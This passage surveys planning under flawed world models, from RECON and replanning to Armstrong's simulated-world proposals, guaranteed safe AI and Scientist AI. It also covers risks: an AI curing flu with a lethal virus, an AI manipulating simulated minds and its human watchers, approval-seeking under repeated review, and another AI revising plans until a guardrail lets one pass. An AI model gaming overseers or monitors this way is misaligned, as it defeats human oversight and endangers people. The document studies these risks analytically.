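If a pessimistic policy also collects the new data for the model, it stays where the model is already accurate, so the uncertain regions remain uncertain. Chen and colleagues call this the acquisition blind spot. Their remedy, RECON, is for agents that learn to imitate an expert. It uses one policy to do the task and another to explore.

Both policies practise in the same world model but receive different rewards:

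main policy: D − 10U

explorer: D + 10UG

Here D measures how closely the behaviour resembles the expert's, U measures uncertainty as the disagreement within an ensemble, and G, between 0 and 1, estimates whether the main policy could recover from where the explorer ends up. To calculate G, the program simulates five steps of the main policy from that point and checks whether its behaviour in the last three resembles its usual behaviour again. Uncertainty therefore lowers the main policy's reward, but raises the explorer's as long as recovery looks possible.

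During training, the explorer controls 150 of the 500 steps in a full attempt, in 15 bursts of ten. The main policy controls the rest and is the only policy used after training. Chen and colleagues report better imitation in walking, navigation and manipulation tasks for the same amount of real interaction.

This safeguard can fail because G comes from the same world model that the explorer is supposed to correct. If the model omits a cliff, it may predict an easy recovery from a place where the robot would fall. Simulating only five steps also misses harm that appears later, such as damage to a patient's heart months after treatment. A hospital would need limits that do not depend on the model, such as a maximum dose or a rule for stopping treatment.

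### Replanning after each observation

Replanning from real observations stops prediction errors from accumulating (see the section on long plans). It requires up-to-date observations and more computing time, but not a second model or retraining.

Replanning updates the state but not the model. Suppose a robot's map shows a gap where there is a wall. The robot drives into the wall, observes that it has not moved, and plans again. The shortest route on the map still goes through the gap, so the robot drives into the wall again. Replanning can help only after the robot marks the gap as blocked on its map.

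A planner also takes longer to detect a false solution when it observes the world less often. In Sommer and Schilling's experiments, RP1 carried out 25 steps between observations. If the gripper missed the cube early on, the arm continued the carrying motion without it until the next observation. More frequent observations would avoid some of those steps, but a planner with an uncorrected model might then choose another false grasp.

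Replanning cannot undo an irreversible step. In the invented building from an earlier section, a robot that sees the glass partition from inside the office can work out that it should have gone through the yard, but the door has already locked behind it.

Continuous treatment of the invented tumour is irreversible in the same way. By the time the error shows up on scans, few sensitive cells remain, so it is too late to switch to the schedule that relied on having many of them.

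A planner can reduce this risk by putting reversible steps first and checking the model's predictions before any step that rules out the alternatives. In the building, the robot could look through the office doorway before going in. This works only if the modeller knows which steps are irreversible. The coarse tumour model does not identify them, because it predicts that a month of rest always restores the same kind of cells that treatment removed.

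### Why excluded solutions stay hidden

These repairs are much better at finding false solutions than excluded ones. A false solution fails when someone tries it, and the failure is evidence against the model. Nobody tries an excluded solution, so it never produces evidence that the model is wrong.

If a model of a maze omits a wall and the planner routes the robot through it, the robot hits the wall and detects the error. If the model instead contains a wall that does not exist, the planner routes the robot around it. The robot arrives, perhaps later than necessary, without detecting the error, because every observation on the route agrees with the model.

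Even unbiased testing can produce this asymmetry. Suppose the standard drug for a disease cures 50 per cent of patients. Many clinics each test two new drugs on five patients, one that cures 60 per cent and one that cures 40 per cent. They adopt a drug if it cures at least four patients and drop it if it cures at most one. (These numbers are invented.)

About 9 per cent of clinics adopt the worse drug by chance, and about 9 per cent drop the better one. The first group keeps using the worse drug, and its low cure rate becomes obvious after a few hundred patients. The clinics that dropped the better drug collect no more results on it, so they never correct their mistake.

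Trying a false solution does not always expose it quickly. A plan's failure reveals a false solution only if someone can tell what would have happened under a different plan. A patient who dies after doctors follow a sepsis planner's advice might have died under any treatment. High-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer shrank tumours, but it took randomised trials to show that patients did not live longer.

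### Looking for excluded solutions

One way to find excluded solutions is to relax the model's assumptions and see which new plans appear. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that can help, although it was designed to explain to users why a planner had found no plan.

Their program drops facts from the model until the problem becomes solvable, which produces an over-approximation. It then lists the subgoals that every plan in the relaxed model must achieve, and finds the first that is impossible once the dropped facts are restored. In one example, rocks prevent a rover from reaching its goal. Without the rocks, the rover can reach the goal, but only by passing through a particular square. The program reports that the rover cannot reach that square.

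A person can then check the obstacle. If the rocks are real and block the rover, the model correctly excludes the route. If they come from an old map, or if the rover could push them aside, the model has excluded a real solution.

The method also accepts an outline of a plan from the user and explains what prevents it. A doctor could propose a schedule that the planner never considered and find out which assumption rules it out. But the method can only drop facts that the model contains. If the model allows only full months of treatment or rest, relaxing its preconditions will not produce a schedule with seven days of treatment in thirty, so someone has to add that option. The method may also have to try very many combinations of facts.

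Sreedharan and colleagues' method starts from a problem with no solution, but a model can also exclude a good solution without anyone noticing, because the planner still finds a mediocre one. A modeller can address this by setting a goal that the best known plan does not meet, such as a route shorter than the current one, and then asking which facts prevent the planner from meeting it.

Another approach is to plan in several models that leave out different things, and to examine any plan that does well in at least one of them. This is the opposite of pessimism, since it ranks plans by their highest prediction. In the table of drug schedules, the planner would try schedule B first, find that it fails, and then try schedule C, which works. An optimistic planner learns from the plans that fail, so it corrects its mistakes as long as each failure is tolerable. The first patients on schedule B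 would lose eight months of remission, so laboratory or animal tests should come first where they can distinguish between the models.

Random trials don't require a theory of what the model has left out. A laboratory could test a few random molecules that its docking program rejected, along with those it recommended. If 1 per cent of the rejected molecules work, 69 random tests give an even chance of finding at least one, and 299 give a 95 per cent chance. Doctors can assign treatments at random only when they have no good reason to believe that one is worse for the patient, so they cannot test many of the plans that a model rejects this way. Random trials are also impractical when there are too many plans and very few of them work, as can happen with monthly treatment schedules. Researchers then need another way to narrow the list before sampling from it.

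## Proposals to have AI plan in an idealised world

In a series of online posts in 2015 and 2016, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at the University of Oxford, proposed having a powerful AI search for plans in a simulated world. The AI's goals would concern only what happens in that world. People would study its plans, decide which ones deserve a real test, and adapt the useful ones.

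In *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*, the simulated world is a sealed room containing a person with advanced cancer, a month's supplies, and equipment such as programmable surgical tools and a machine for mixing chemicals. People define "alive and not having cancer" as well as they can, and the AI sends commands to the equipment to achieve this. Armstrong expects its first solution to kill the patient through some gap in the definition. People then close the gap and run the simulation again. He expects that after a few rounds the AI will produce a procedure that looks like a cure, which doctors can examine to see whether it would work on real patients.

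Nobody carries out the plan automatically, so a false solution wastes only the time it takes to recognise it. But Armstrong assumes an almost perfect model of the room and the patient, including at least a full simulation of the patient's brain. He suggests that with a worse model, the AI might return a broad category of strategies instead of a single best one. He calls the general problem of planning in an inferior model "unsolved".

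### Testing models to destruction

In 2016 Armstrong described a version that needs much less detail and shuts the AI down if it detects outside interference. The AI might receive a library of possible drugs and a description of one site on a protein, then list the drugs most likely to bind there. Some would bind only in the model. Armstrong thinks a laboratory testing the top 1,000 would probably find one that really binds, or learn that the model of molecular interactions is "woefully bad".

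If one in 1,000 such suggestions binds, testing 1,000 gives a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. If none of the 1,000 binds, the laboratory can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below three in 1,000. The protein might still have good drugs, since artefacts could have kept them out of the top 1,000. Chemists already search this way with docking programs, without needing a powerful AI.

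Armstrong calls the general approach "testing models to destruction". People give the AI an objective and a model of molecules, planets or a society, then see how it reaches the objective. Sometimes it proposes something that breaks the model, such as setting interest rates to −1 per cent. People then have to decide whether they have found a flaw in the model or a good idea. If it is a flaw, they patch the model and run the AI again. If it is a good idea, they look for a practical way to achieve the same effect.

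The interest-rate example shows how hard that decision can be. An economist who built a model assuming that rates never fall below zero might have dismissed the proposal as a bug. By the time Armstrong wrote, central banks in Switzerland and Japan had set negative rates.

This approach makes use of model exploitation, because a search that is good at finding false solutions also exposes the model errors that produce them. It does little to find solutions the model excludes, because the AI never proposes them.

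Armstrong also warns against too many rounds of testing and patching. Each round keeps whatever people approve of, so the process becomes a search for human approval. To use invented figures, suppose 1 per cent of the AI's proposals work, 9 per cent look right to reviewers but don't work, and 90 per cent are obviously wrong. Removing the obvious failures raises the share that works from 1 to 10 per cent. More rounds with the same reviewers can't raise it further, because the reviewers can't tell the remaining failures from the successes unless somebody runs an experiment.

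### Whether a model of cancer can be good enough

In an August 2015 discussion under one of the posts, readers considered how anyone would create an adequate model. Armstrong answered that the model needs only enough detail for the problem at hand. A reader replied that this might be a great deal, since a model for curing cancer would have to include every molecule of every cell in the body and how it interacts under all possible conditions. The reader argued that a simpler model risks "cutting off all of the good solutions" or creating false ones through its shortcuts, and doubted that an unaided human could build the full model for a very long time, if ever.

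The response is almost certainly Armstrong's, because its author refers to "my comment" that the problem of simplified models is unsolved. He begins by agreeing, but considers simplified models a different kind of problem from designing an AI that wants what people want. He argues that getting a precise enough model is hard but not an open philosophical problem, and that some simpler versions of it are tractable.

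A coarse model can exclude good solutions and create false ones, but finding a useful treatment doesn't always require a detailed model. The adaptive schedule for abiraterone, a prostate cancer drug, came from a model that included three cell types and no molecules. The schedule seems to have helped patients, even though the model's predictions were far too optimistic.

Armstrong's reply, that a model needs "enough detail for the problem", is useful only if a modeller can tell which details are needed before anyone has found a solution. Srivastava and colleagues' result on dropping facts suggests that this is sometimes possible, because a modeller can list every fact that the available actions depend on without knowing which actions the final plan will use.

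For a robot with a few actions, the list of things to model may be short. In the search for a cancer cure, the actions might include giving the patient any possible molecule, and the effects of this whole range of molecules depend on almost everything in the body, so the model would again have to be nearly complete. To shorten the list, the modeller has to rule out most actions in advance, which requires guessing what kind of cure to look for. Someone who expects a poison that kills dividing cells can leave out T cells, but this excludes checkpoint inhibitors. A modeller could include T cells without knowing the drug, but would have to suspect that the immune system matters.

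So the modeller needs to know roughly where the solution lies, though not the solution itself. If that guess is wrong, automatic refinement and pessimism do little to reveal the mistake, because both guard against false solutions rather than the exclusion of good ones.

Armstrong is partly right to contrast this problem with that of human values, since experiments can show that a model predicts badly but not what people ought to want. But philosophical questions remain. Demski and Garrabrant list reasoning with models at several levels among the unsolved problems of their field, and Armstrong's proposal for richer models relies on "bridging laws" between levels, such as a rule that a person dies when certain cells collapse. The sealed room also requires a definition of a healthy patient, which depends on what people want.

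### Whether the AI could invent anything

One reader of the fake-cancer post argued that an AI that can't update an inaccurate world model isn't a very good AI. If programmers simulated blood flow, a tumour and a scalpel, they might get a superb surgeon, but it could not invent a new kind of treatment. The reader suggested that an ordinary evolutionary algorithm would then do almost as well.

Others replied that a fixed set of rules still allows inventions. If the model describes physics and chemistry, the AI can design a new molecule or build new tools from the ones in the room. Both sides have a point because they are imagining models at different levels of detail. If the only actions in the model are cuts with a scalpel, every drug is excluded. Modelling atoms would exclude very few treatments, but the model would be far too large to search in full.

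One reader proposed a compromise in which the simulation would follow known scientific laws and pause whenever events became too uncertain. People could then stop it, or run a real experiment and feed the result back into the model. This would add detail where the AI's plans require it, without anyone deciding in advance which details matter. However, it works only if the program can detect its own uncertainty. The coarse tumour model would never pause, because nothing in it marks the resistant cells as missing.

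### Why a richer world is also more dangerous

In Armstrong's flu example, the AI's plan works in both the model and the world. People give the AI detailed models of biology and epidemics and ask it to cure the flu. It designs a virus that rewrites the DNA of the people it infects, making them almost immune. The design passes a test, so people release the virus. A few years later it kills everyone, which also ends the flu.

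The fault here lies in the goal, which doesn't require keeping people alive, and in the test, which ended too soon. Armstrong concludes that people have to make sure that a solution works in an acceptable way and that this is the *only* way it works.

He argues that this is easier when the virtual world is further from the real one. A list of molecules that might bind to a protein leaves the AI little room to hide a second effect, while a detailed model of human biology leaves plenty. A rich model could also contain human-like minds for the AI to manipulate, and tricks that work on them might work on the people watching. Armstrong therefore recommends leaving such minds out, although the patient in his sealed room had one. (Readers of that post also objected that a perfectly simulated patient might be conscious and suffer. Armstrong admitted that he hadn't yet considered this.)

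The same detail makes the results more useful, so following Armstrong's advice on safety makes the AI less useful. Detail also helps people find harm. Armstrong notes that the flu model could include a definition of death, and people could then check whether anyone dies. They could simulate 50 years in an afternoon, which no clinical trial can do. Removing detail makes it harder for the AI to aim at a harmful solution, but the AI could still find one by accident. If the model left out deaths, for example, the AI might recommend a lethal virus, and the simulation would not show that it kills people.

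### Doubts that solutions would transfer

In a later discussion of a similar proposal, one participant doubted that anyone could build a virtual world realistic enough for its solutions to work in the real world, even after some adjustment. Human designers apply many constraints that they can't easily put into words. Occasionally one turns out to be unnecessary, and a designer who breaks it gets credit for original thinking, but most are useful and also narrow the search for solutions. The AI would have none of these constraints unless somebody wrote them into the virtual world.

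The proposal's defender accepted that this would limit the method but replied that many engineering tasks need no more physics than people already know. That seems right for designing a bracket or an aerial, where a designer can compute the important forces and test a prototype cheaply, but it applies much less to treating a patient.

There is some evidence that solutions found in a model transfer to the real system. Dreamer 4 practised only inside its learned model and still found diamonds in the real Minecraft, though rarely, and docking scores do predict which molecules bind. In both cases, the researchers had a lot of data about the system in which they would use the result. Neither case involved a planner that could search a model as thoroughly as Armstrong imagines, and such a planner would find more of the model's errors.

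### Checking a plan against an explicit model

Armstrong relies on people to examine the AI's solutions. David Dalrymple and co-authors (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose giving much of that work to a program that produces a proof. Their framework has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
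- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For a dosing system, the specification might require the chance of a fatal drug reaction to stay below 1 per cent. The world model predicts how doses affect the body, and the verifier has to show that the system's policy keeps the chance below that limit. The proof can bound a probability, so the world model doesn't have to predict each patient's response with certainty.

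The framework also allows for uncertainty about the model itself. A modeller can assign probabilities to several candidate models or require the guarantee to hold in every model in a set, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose, using invented figures, that the dosing policy has a 0.1 per cent risk in a model with a probability of 90 per cent, a 0.5 per cent risk in one with a probability of 9 per cent, and a 50 per cent risk in one with a probability of 1 per cent. The weighted average risk is about 0.6 per cent, so the policy passes. If the limit has to hold in all three models, the policy fails because of the third. Neither method covers a model that nobody has written down, so engineers can also monitor the system in use and switch to a simple, safe fallback when observations contradict the predictions.

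Critics reply that a proof holds only for the model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that guarantees about AI in the physical world will at best apply to rough approximations, over short periods. A verifier could correctly prove that continuous treatment cures the tumour in the coarse model, and the real patient would still relapse.

Dalrymple and co-authors accept that every guarantee is relative to the world model. They argue that experts can inspect and test the assumptions in an explicit model, which is much harder when the assumptions are implicit in a neural network. They also rank world models by how much assurance they give, from black-box simulators, to models that experts have audited, to models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws.

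A safety proof doesn't need an exact model. An over-approximation includes every outcome that could really happen, and usually some that couldn't, so a policy that is safe in all of them is also safe in the world. Engineers reason similarly when they design a bridge for heavier loads than they expect it to carry. But somebody has to know that the model leaves out no possible outcome, which is far easier for a bridge than for a tumour. If the model includes too many outcomes that can't happen, it may also be impossible to prove that any useful plan is safe. The approach therefore looks most promising for machines whose possible failures engineers already understand.

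### Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI

The largest attempt to apply the framework has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its 2024 plan had three strands: mathematical languages and tools for writing world models and specifications, AI systems that help to write them and to find provably safe policies, and trials in areas such as electricity grids. The intended product was a "gatekeeper" that checks the actions of another, more capable AI before they take effect. Grids suit this approach better than patients do, because engineers built them and already have detailed models of how they behave.

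Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 framework who also joined the ARIA programme, has proposed a different design called Scientist AI. He and his colleagues described it in 2025, and that June he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of Scientist AI generates theories to explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system has no goals of its own in the world. It could help researchers form hypotheses, or act as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the predicted probability of harm is too high.

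Because the system weighs many theories, it should be less confident where several fit the data but disagree. This is meant to avoid the overconfidence of relying on a single model. Bengio and his colleagues also expect its probabilities to become more accurate with more computing power, whereas a planner with a fixed, flawed model may use the extra power to exploit the flaws.

A system without goals can still become part of a planner. If a hospital asked Scientist AI to predict the results of a million drug schedules and chose the one with the highest predicted survival, the hospital would be doing the search, and the optimiser's curse would apply to its choice. The same problem arises when a guardrail rejects a plan and another AI keeps revising it until one version passes.
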